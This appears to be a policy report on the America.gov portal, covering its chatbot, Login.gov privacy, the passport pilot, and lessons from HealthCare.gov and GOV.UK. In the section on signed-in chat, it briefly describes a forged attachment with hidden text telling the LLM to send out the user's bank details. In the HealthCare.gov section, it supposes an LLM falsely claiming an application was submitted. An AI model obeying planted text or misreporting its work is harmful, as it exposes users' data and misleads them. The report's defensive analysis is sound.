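America.gov is due to offer forms and renewals by early 2027, but M-26-18 doesn't require high-impact services to offer Login.gov until the end of August. The first services on the site will therefore probably come from agencies that already use Login.gov or volunteer to adopt it early.

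### How one account can link a person's dealings

The America.gov order promises not to create a central system of records. Taken literally, that promise is already hard to keep, because Login.gov is such a system. GSA registered it under the Privacy Act in 2017. But Login.gov holds identity details, not benefit files, and the agencies' own records are supposed to stay separate.

Agencies' records can be kept separate and still be easy to link. If Ruth signs in to Medicare on Monday, Veterans Affairs on Tuesday and the Small Business Administration on Wednesday, each agency keeps its own file. But Login.gov needs to know where to send her each time, and its account page already shows users which agencies they have connected to. Someone with a log of those three visits could reasonably guess that she is over 65, has a connection to the military and is thinking about starting a business.

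Login.gov gives each agency a different identifier for the same person, which reduces the risk that agencies will link their records about that person. Two agencies that compared only those identifiers would find no match, but they could quickly match the records if both also received the person's Social Security number.

In 2015, before Login.gov existed, the computer scientists Luís Brandão, Nicolas Christin and George Danezis published a paper on Verify and a similar US government hub. They found that the hubs could link a person's visits to different services, and that someone who took control of a hub could impersonate its users. They proposed cryptographic changes that would let a hub pass on an identity without being able to link the person's visits. GSA could also delete sign-in logs quickly, but it needs some history to investigate fraud, which victims may take months to notice.

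Login.gov requires the user's permission before it shares information with an agency, but its published terms have also allowed GSA to share data for authorized law enforcement purposes and when responding to a breach. The order doesn't set limits on the sign-in logs. OMB's memo on carrying it out could do so by stating what Login.gov records, who may search those records and when GSA deletes them.

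### Tracking software

At the launch, Gebbia promised that America.gov does not track its visitors, and the site's privacy page repeats this. That promise and the one not to save conversations do not automatically extend to Login.gov or the agency pages that America.gov links to.

Two days later, *America.gov launches with privacy pledge as Login.gov code raises tracking questions* (Kimery, 2026) drew attention to a persistent browser identifier and analytics in Login.gov. A persistent identifier is a code that lets a website recognize the same browser on a later visit. Login.gov can put one to good use by letting Ruth skip the second factor on her own computer and by flagging attempts to sign in as her from a new one. The same code could also connect visits that she thought were separate, so it matters how long Login.gov keeps it and whether anyone uses it for anything besides security.

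Login.gov's public home page, *The public's one account for government*, also loads Google Tag Manager, a tool for adding other software, such as visitor statistics, to a page. Many federal sites use it. Its presence on the home page isn't evidence of what Google receives or of anything about the separate pages where people enter their passwords.

The NDS's own work had drawn complaints earlier. The Guardian reported in June 2026 on tracking software in websites the studio had built. Notice the Map's *Federal digital identity is migrating toward the White House*, which has no named author, claims that several federal sites contain code from the analytics company PostHog, including its session recorder on one site. It also claims that federal registries hold no privacy assessments for the studio's programs. A programmer could check the first claim fairly easily. The second is weaker evidence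 than it sounds, because an agency could have filed an assessment under its own name for a site that the NDS built.

The Guardian published its report three months before America.gov opened, so the report isn't evidence of what that site does. But a session recorder would be a serious privacy problem there. This software records clicks, scrolling and sometimes typing so that designers can replay a visit. If it ran on a page with a chat box and didn't hide the text, it could keep a copy of every conversation even if the chatbot deleted them as promised. An independent test should therefore examine all the data the page sends, including data sent to companies other than the AI suppliers.

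### The order on information silos

Trump signed an order in March 2025 that is in tension with the promise to keep records separate. The White House's *Executive Order 14243* (2025) directs agency heads to give designated officials "full and prompt access to all unclassified agency records", data and computer systems so they can find waste, fraud and abuse. This includes "sharing and consolidation" of records between agencies. The order also seeks "unfettered access" to data from state programs that receive federal money, even when a private company stores the data.

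All of this applies only as far as the law allows, and the Privacy Act and tax law restrict many such transfers. The aim is reasonable, since an agency that doesn't learn of a death may go on paying a pension for years. But the order also gave agencies 30 days to rescind guidance that stood in the way of sharing. The Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, argues in *Pitfalls of Trump’s Info Silo Executive Order Compromise Privacy* that the order threatens the safeguards on how agencies collect and use sensitive data. A U.S. House bill to make the order permanent, *H.R. 6749*, went to committee in December 2025.

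The government has already shared personal data for purposes other than fighting fraud. In August 2025, under an agreement between their departments, the IRS gave immigration authorities the addresses that about 47,000 taxpayers had provided in order to pay tax. A federal judge blocked further transfers in November, finding that the IRS had probably broken the law.

The two executive orders don't strictly contradict each other. One promises that America.gov won't create a central database, and the other encourages officials to combine existing records. But the distinction offers little comfort to someone deciding whether to sign in, because an official who can search five agencies' files with the same Social Security number doesn't need a central database to combine them.

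### When the chatbot knows who is asking

Signing in could make the answers much better. With access to Ruth's Social Security file, the chatbot might find the record of her remarriage at 62 and the right rule, provided she had reported the marriage. M-26-18 also encourages agencies to fill in forms with details people have already given, if they consent and the law permits.

Signing in also changes what the government can learn from a question. Charles Richmond, the retired welder, asked how much he could earn without losing his disability pension. If he typed that into America.gov anonymously, it could have come from anyone, but if he signed in first, the government would learn that a particular pensioner may be about to take a job. A record of the exchange could help him prove later that he got bad advice, but an official searching for overpayments might treat it as a reason to investigate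 him. People who expect that will ask fewer questions, or ask a commercial chatbot instead.

A stolen account also becomes more useful to a thief, because a chatbot with access to several agencies could summarize everything on request, whereas a thief who gets into an agency's website today has to know where to look. Attached files are another danger. A forged letter could contain hidden text instructing the LLM to look up the user's bank details and include them in a link. If the user isn't signed in, the LLM has no records to look up. Before connecting the chatbot to people's records, GSA would need to make sure that the LLM can't obtain or send such details by itself, even if an attached file contains instructions to do so.

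The promise not to save conversations will also need rewriting, because people can't continue and track applications inside America.gov unless some system stores what they have done. An agency could keep the application while America.gov discards the related chat. The site could also keep general questions anonymous after the second phase begins, and ask permission each time before the chatbot opens a personal file. Ruth could then find out whether remarriage affects her benefit before identifying herself.

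## After the answer: completing an application or reaching a person

Once someone has signed in, the agency knows who is applying, but it still has to collect the application, check it against the rules and decide whether to approve it. America.gov has begun to do part of this work for one service. The State Department scheduled a pilot for 16 November 2026 in which some adults can apply for a first passport without visiting an office. Dille (2026) reported in *State Department to pilot online passport applications for first-time applicants* that people would reach the pilot through America.gov.

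### One passport application, step by step

Suppose Ana became a US citizen in October and wants her first passport. She would normally have to apply in person. The Congressional Research Service (2024) counted more than 7,400 places that accept such applications, including post offices, public libraries and court clerks' offices.

*New Online Passport Application Process for Newly Naturalized Cubans Starts Monday* (Sanchez, 2026) describes the steps that replace the visit, citing a State Department notice. Ana answers questions on America.gov to find out whether she qualifies. The site sends her to Login.gov to prove her identity, which includes a face check. Back on America.gov, she reviews her details, adds her immigration registration number, occupation and emergency contact, and uploads a photo. She then records a video of herself declaring, under penalty of perjury, that everything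 is true.

A passport agent reviews the video with the rest of the application. If the agent approves the application, the department mails the passport. Ana pays $165, the same as she would at a post office. This includes the $35 fee for the in-person step, because an official still has to review her oath and identity evidence.

| Step | America.gov's part for Ana | Who is responsible |
|---|---|---|
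| Question | Answers it and checks whether she can join the pilot | GSA runs the site; the State Department sets the conditions |
| Form | Collects her details | State Department |
| Identity | Sends her to Login.gov | GSA and the State Department |
| Evidence | Collects her photo and video | State Department |
| Eligibility rules | None beyond the first questions | Congress and the State Department |
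| Decision | None | A passport agent |
| Appeal | None | State Department or a court |

For other federal services, America.gov still seems to cover only the first row of the table. The promised version would cover the first four rows and let people track what happens afterwards. Nobody has promised that it will decide applications or hear appeals. If the State Department concluded that Ana wasn't a citizen, she could ask a federal court to declare that she is.

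The pilot also accepts people who once held a passport but can't use the renewal form. It excludes children, applicants abroad and anyone who needs to submit an affidavit or a court order. Mobile driver's licenses don't count as identification.

Starting with naturalized citizens was a sensible choice, probably because the federal government issued their proof of citizenship. Most Americans prove theirs with a birth certificate issued by a state, territory or city. The department plans to accept birth certificates in a later phase, which will be a much harder test of the back-end systems.

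### Which promises America.gov has met

Officials gave several dates for the services that America.gov would offer:

| Promise | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| First passports online "starting next year" (Secretary of State Marco Rubio) | A limited pilot was due to open early, on 16 November |
| Online passport applications begin in December 2026 (Mary Bati of the NDS) | The same pilot, also early |
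| Passport renewals in early 2027 | Not due; the State Department already renews some passports on its own site |
| "Forms, applications, renewals all in one place" by early 2027 | Not due; passports are the only service known to have started |
| The "vast majority" of Americans can apply for passports online by the end of 2027 | Not due; most first-time applicants still have to go in person |

Rubio's promise comes from IANS's *First US passport to go fully online* (2026), and the date for renewals from Quintet (2026), in *Americans Will Soon Apply for Passports on iPhone. Could Canada Follow?*

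The State Department had started with a smaller group. In its *Request for Non-Substantive Change*, it planned to invite about 500 people to renew their passports between late May and early July, on a platform it hosted and the NDS designed. They would receive passports commemorating the country's 250th anniversary. The platform left out some questions, including the applicant's occupation, but the department expected to make the same decisions without them. The form in the November pilot includes occupation again, so the simpler version may have been practical only for a hand-picked group.

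The end-of-2027 promise looks optimistic. Online passport renewal was an easier problem because the State Department already had a file on every applicant, yet it took much longer than officials expected. The 2022 pilot received over 500,000 applications before the department paused it early the next year, according to Nextgov/FCW's *State Department launches limited online passport renewal* (2024). The service missed two announced return dates before relaunching as a limited test in June 2024. MPR News (2024) reported in September that it was fully operational.

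The first pilot therefore began at least 20 months before full operation. At the same pace, first-time applications would open fully in the summer of 2028. The department has more experience now, so it may well be faster, but its pilot is scheduled to run until 20 November 2027. That leaves about six weeks to turn the pilot into a service for nearly everyone, unless the department adds the later groups while the pilot is running.

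Rules can also keep people out even when the technology works. The State Department limited online renewal to people whose passports had a year or less left and, according to an August notice in the Federal Register, had not widened eligibility since 2022. Under that limit, no improvement to America.gov would help people with more than a year left renew online. The State Department (2026) has proposed dropping it.

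In-person help has become harder to find in some towns. In February 2026 the department ordered nonprofit public libraries to stop taking passport applications, because it read the law as barring nongovernmental organizations from keeping the fees. The Immigration Policy Tracking Project (2026) cites an American Library Association estimate of about 1,400 such libraries, or 15% of the country's public libraries. Someone who can't use the pilot may now have to travel farther.

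### HealthCare.gov's first two months

The federal government launched HealthCare.gov before the systems behind it were ready. The site went online on 1 October 2013 so that people in 36 states could buy insurance under the Affordable Care Act. Millions of people visited on the first day, but only six enrolled, according to notes from internal meetings that a House committee released. By the end of the second day, 248 people had enrolled.

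The first obstacle was the sign-in system, which could not handle everyone who had to open an account. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which ran the project, had dropped a feature for comparing plans anonymously, so even people who only wanted to see prices needed an account.

To enroll someone, the website had to check their citizenship and income with several other agencies, calculate their subsidy and send an enrollment file to an insurer. CMS later estimated that up to a quarter of the files from October and November had errors, and some never arrived, so an applicant could complete the application and still not have insurance. The system for paying insurers was also unfinished. Henry Chao, a senior CMS technology official, told Congress that November that 30% to 40% of the project's systems still had to be built.

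In 2016, the Health and Human Services Department's inspector general published a detailed diagnosis that identified the lack of clear leadership as the most important failure. CMS spent so long settling policy that it left too little time to build the software, and its managers kept to the launch date despite repeated warnings. They also supervised the main contract poorly. The software was bad, and the people building it had known about many of the problems.

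The White House sent in Jeffrey Zients, a management specialist, and engineers from technology companies. CMS put one contractor in charge of coordinating the repairs, and the team began to measure the whole system and fix the worst faults first. By 1 December it had made more than 400 fixes, and the site was working more than 90% of the time, up from about 43% in early November. About 5.4 million people had chosen a plan through the federal marketplace by the end of the first enrollment season.

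The passport pilot avoids HealthCare.gov's worst mistakes because it began with a small group and one agency. If it fails, Ana can still go to a post office. The risk will grow as the White House connects more services, particularly if officials treat "early 2027" as a fixed deadline.

When HealthCare.gov failed, visitors saw error messages and frozen pages. An LLM might hide a similar failure by writing that it has submitted an application when the agency's system hasn't responded and nothing has arrived. America.gov should therefore take every confirmation number and status directly from the agency's records, and the LLM should never write them.

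### Britain rebuilds 25 services

The UK's GDS worked on the services themselves soon after it opened GOV.UK. In January 2013, GDS and several departments set out to rebuild 25 heavily used services in 400 working days. By the deadline in March 2015, the public could use 20 of them, 15 in finished versions and five still in testing.

Some of the best work on government applications involved cutting questions. The team rebuilding the application for Carer's Allowance, a benefit for people who look after a disabled person, removed 170 unnecessary questions, almost half the form. A chatbot that helped people through the old form would have made those questions easier to answer without removing them.

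Online voter registration improved the form people filled in but not the record-keeping behind it. People could register in a few minutes, but they couldn't check on the website whether they were already on the electoral roll, because local officials keep separate registers. Many applied again to be safe. The Electoral Commission found that 38% of applications during the 2016 referendum campaign were duplicates, and local staff had to deal with them.

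The program's worst failure involved farm subsidies. The online system let farmers draw their land on a map, but it was so slow that in March 2015 the Rural Payments Agency went back to paper forms. Its staff then had to type the paper applications into a system designed to receive them online. The cost of the wider program rose from £155 million to £215 million. Only 38% of farmers received their money on the first day of payments that December, compared with more than 90% in earlier years.

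The British results are mixed, but GDS had teams inside the departments with permission to change the form and sometimes the process behind it. The NDS has no such teams. GDS still missed its target with 25 services, and the America.gov order applies to every large service it doesn't exempt.

### The proposal to change the systems underneath

In October 2026, former government technology officials proposed a plan for America.gov that would go beyond a single portal and change the systems that decide eligibility and enroll people in federal and state benefits (Robles, 2026, *Ex-government tech leaders pitch new vision for America.gov*). Rogers (2026) made a similar complaint in a column on the conservative site Townhall, headlined *America.gov Built a Front Door. Show Us the House*.

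The NDS leaves eligibility systems to the agencies. FedScoop reported that Bati told Fed Gov Today the studio works with agencies to "expose some of the services they have available". This is faster than rebuilding those systems before connecting to them, and it doesn't require new legislation. But if an agency's process is bad, the connection only gets applications to it faster.

Completing applications for several federal programs through one site is difficult partly because the programs define common terms differently. *Government service delivery needs standard definitions, former government tech leaders say* (Robles, 2026) reported in July that backers of an earlier proposal wanted Congress to align these definitions. For example, two roommates who buy and cook food together usually count as one household for food aid, but Medicaid normally counts them separately because it bases households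 mainly on tax returns. If America.gov copied "household size: 2" from the food aid application to the Medicaid application, the Medicaid application would be wrong.

Congress would have to change the statutory definitions, but other changes may not need a new law. The Roosevelt Institute's *Public Digital Infrastructure for a Safety Net That Delivers* offers a plan for a future administration to automate benefits and reduce paperwork under existing legal authority. The two approaches are fairly compatible, since agencies could share data and simplify forms while Congress debated the definitions.

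The Public Benefits Studio (2026), a team inside GSA, had already looked at automatic enrollment. It pointed to the National Verifier, which checks whether people qualify for Lifeline, a federal discount on phone and internet service. The verifier has reduced manual checks and administrative costs. But the team found that most large programs already have their own combined systems for eligibility and enrollment, so a new federal system would often duplicate one that a state is paying to maintain.

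### Why a federal site can't complete a Medicaid application by itself

Medicaid and food aid (the Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program, or SNAP) are among the services people would most expect to find on a single government portal. The federal government funds much of both programs and writes many of the rules, but states take applications and decide them. America.gov would therefore need to connect with dozens of systems that differ in rules, forms and age.

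The Digital Government Hub quotes the example of a mother who needs more than an hour to apply for food and cash assistance, on a form that doesn't work on her phone. Applying for Medicaid takes another 45 minutes. For help with energy bills, she has to make an appointment by phone and then fill in more forms in person. Many families already have a better option, because 35 states offered a combined application for at least three programs by 2025.

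The National Health Law Program (2026), which advocates for people with low incomes, warned that many states' Medicaid systems already fail to apply the rules consistently, keep track of cases or send clear and lawful notices. Even a perfect form on America.gov would not fix these problems. Ana's application goes to one department, but whether a Medicaid application from the same page reaches a reliable system could depend on the applicant's state.

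States are also busy preparing for a Medicaid deadline. The 2025 budget law, H.R. 1, requires many adults on Medicaid to show that they work or qualify for an exemption. Digital Benefits Network's *Implementing Benefits Eligibility + Enrollment Systems* (2025) draws on interviews with leaders from seven states about the changes. Federal officials had until 1 June 2026 to publish the final Medicaid rule, and states have until 31 December to put it into practice, according to the Digital Government Hub. States also complained that instructions on food aid came late. In 2025 the new benefit amounts arrived in mid-August, about six weeks before states had to use them.

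A state technology office working through December on those rules will have few programmers free to connect its system to America.gov. But the federal government has some influence through funding. It usually pays 90% of the cost of designing and building a state Medicaid system and 75% of the cost of running it, according to the Niskanen Center's *Don't let work requirements become the next expensive government tech meltdown*. CMS could make a common connection a condition of that funding. Few states could easily refuse, since a state would pay only $10 million of the cost of a $100 million system.

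Some steps would remain even with a perfect connection. Code for America's *Safety Net Blueprint*, a model design for state benefit systems, includes checks against federal data, the interview that food aid applicants normally need, and ten days' notice before a state cuts benefits. The notice takes time, but it gives a family the chance to correct a mistake before the money stops.

HealthCare.gov had trouble with this handoff too. In late 2013 the site could show people that they probably qualified for Medicaid but couldn't send complete applications to the states. Some applicants waited months because federal and state records were both incomplete.

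### When AI takes the action

Ana fills in her own form. At the next stage, an AI agent would fill it in for her after she types "get me a passport". Ukraine has gone furthest in this direction. In September 2025 it opened a public test of Diia.AI, an assistant that runs on Google's Gemini, on the government's Diia portal. A signed-in user could ask the assistant for an income certificate, and the system would request it from the tax records and deliver it to the user's account.

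At launch, this was the only service that Diia.AI completed, though officials promised more. It was a good first choice because the data was already in a government register, nobody had to judge whether the applicant was eligible, and an unwanted certificate did little harm. Completing the service is progress over answering a question about it, but it is very little evidence that an AI can handle a disability claim.

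Britain's version is at an earlier stage. In January 2026 the government announced that Anthropic would help it build an assistant for GOV.UK, beginning with people looking for work. It is meant to give career advice, help users find training and direct them to suitable support. The government does not appear to have reported that the assistant has completed an application for any jobseeker.

A wrong action differs from a wrong answer because the error enters an official record. If a chatbot tells Ana that her registration number is optional, she may notice the mistake when the form requires it. If an agent enters somebody else's number, a passport officer may suspect fraud, and Ana has to explain a statement she never read. An agent could also send the same application twice, or withdraw a claim when the user only asked how to withdraw it. Correcting the chat afterwards doesn't cancel what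 the agency has already received.

The applicant is also legally responsible for the form's contents. The State Department warns that nobody else may sign or submit a passport application for the applicant, and Sanchez reports that the department says websites offering to do so may be fraudulent. That seems to allow an AI to prepare the form, but not to take the oath or submit the application. Ana's video oath is therefore a useful safeguard, as long as she sees the finished form before she records the oath.

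For less formal services, designers have to build the barrier themselves. The agent should show exactly what it is about to send, mark any details it inferred rather than copied, and wait for approval. The agency's system can number each application and reject duplicates. It could also give people a day or two to cancel before staff begin work. But every confirmation slows the agent down, and people who have clicked "approve" 15 times tend to stop reading. It makes more sense to require one careful check before anything that costs money, ends a benefit or makes a legal declaration.

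### Reaching a person at Social Security

The chatbot wrongly discouraged Ruth from claiming a survivor's benefit. Even after learning the right rule, she would have trouble finishing her claim online, because Social Security has traditionally taken survivors' claims by phone or in person. She would probably call the agency's national number, where another AI might answer.

The Social Security Administration expanded an AI telephone agent in 2025 to handle routine requests. Its commissioner, Frank Bisignano, credited new technology with shorter waits. In August 2025, KFF Health News reported that Biden administration officials had tested the bot and decided not to release it because it performed poorly. The agency may have improved it since, and a bot that handles a simple request at midnight saves somebody a later call. But people who call about a death or a stopped payment often have a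 problem that the menu options don't cover.

Staff for Senator Elizabeth Warren called the number 50 times in June and July 2025. On more than half of the calls, they never reached a person. When someone answered, the average wait was about an hour and 40 minutes, far longer than the agency's published figures. Fifty calls is a small sample and Warren was a critic of the agency, but the difference is too large for sampling alone to explain.

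Part of it comes from how the agency counts. When callers choose a callback, its average records their waiting time as zero. Suppose 40 out of 100 callers hold for 15 minutes and the other 60 get a call back an hour later. The published average would be

(40 × 15 + 60 × 0) / 100 = 6 minutes,

although the callers waited 42 minutes on average. A callback is more pleasant than an hour of hold music, so the option itself is an improvement. The statistic just can't show how soon people get help.

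The alternatives to the phone were also shrinking. Nextgov reported in December 2025 that Social Security wanted to halve visits to its field offices in fiscal year 2026, to about 15 million. That would be a success only if people finished online instead of giving up. In October 2026 Government Executive linked federal workforce cuts to lower satisfaction with government services. Only the State Department and GSA had improved on the year before. Those two agencies are behind the passport pilot, so they are among the better places to try it, and Social Security may be a harder one.

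Ruth needs a person who will ask when she remarried. A claims representative could do that in a minute and start her application on the same call. If the representative told her the wrong rule, she would also have the protection for misinformed claimants, which probably doesn't apply to wrong answers from a chatbot.

### USA.gov's contact center

GSA already employs people who could help when America.gov's chatbot can't. Agents at USA.gov's contact center answer general questions about government in English and Spanish on weekdays. They can't open someone's Social Security file or decide a claim, but they can work out which agency handles the problem and give the caller its number. This is most valuable to people who can't phrase their question well enough for a chatbot.

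America.gov does not appear to offer a direct transfer to these agents. Adding one would require few staff for a site meant to serve the whole country. Suppose each of the 100 million people Google hopes to reach asks one question in a year, and one in a hundred then needs a ten-minute call. Those million calls would take about 167,000 hours, or the working time of around 95 full-time employees. GSA would need more than that because calls bunch together on Monday mornings.

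If Ruth agrees, the chatbot could also pass the conversation to the contact center agent so that she doesn't have to start again. The agent should be able to report a wrong answer to the people who run the chatbot. Otherwise the contact center will keep correcting the same mistake.

### Language and accessibility

More than 25 million people in the United States speak English less than very well, and many of them speak Chinese, Vietnamese or another language that America.gov's speech feature didn't cover at launch. LLMs can usually write in those languages, but a translated answer doesn't help much if the application is only in English and the person on the phone speaks only English. This matters particularly for the passport pilot because its first users are naturalized citizens, and some older immigrants can become citizens without passing the English test.

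Federal policy has moved away from requiring language help. In March 2025, Trump signed an executive order that made English the official language and revoked a 2000 order requiring agencies to improve access for people with limited English. Agencies may still offer other languages, so the NDS could add them without a new policy.

The law is stricter on disability. Section 508 of the Rehabilitation Act requires federal agencies to make their technology accessible, with limited exceptions. In practice, a blind person's screen reader must be able to find the chat box and read each new reply aloud, and ordinary text needs a contrast ratio of at least 4.5 to 1 with its background. Light gray text (#999999) on white has a ratio of only about 2.8 to 1.

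Web designers criticized the NDS's own website soon after it appeared in August 2025, including for barriers to people with disabilities. The NDS does not appear to have published a detailed reply. Those complaints are a good reason to publish an accessibility test of America.gov, although they aren't evidence about that more important site. Automated checkers can catch weak contrast and missing labels, but they can't show whether a person can finish a passport application. Testing that requires somebody who uses a screen reader every day to try the whole application.

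The video oath needs that kind of test most. A blind applicant has to position her face in the frame, and a deaf applicant may sign instead of speaking. Someone who has had a stroke may not be able to recite the declaration. The simplest solution is to let a passport agent take the oath over a live video call, with an interpreter if necessary. Until the department offers this, some of the people who find it hardest to get to a post office may still have to go.
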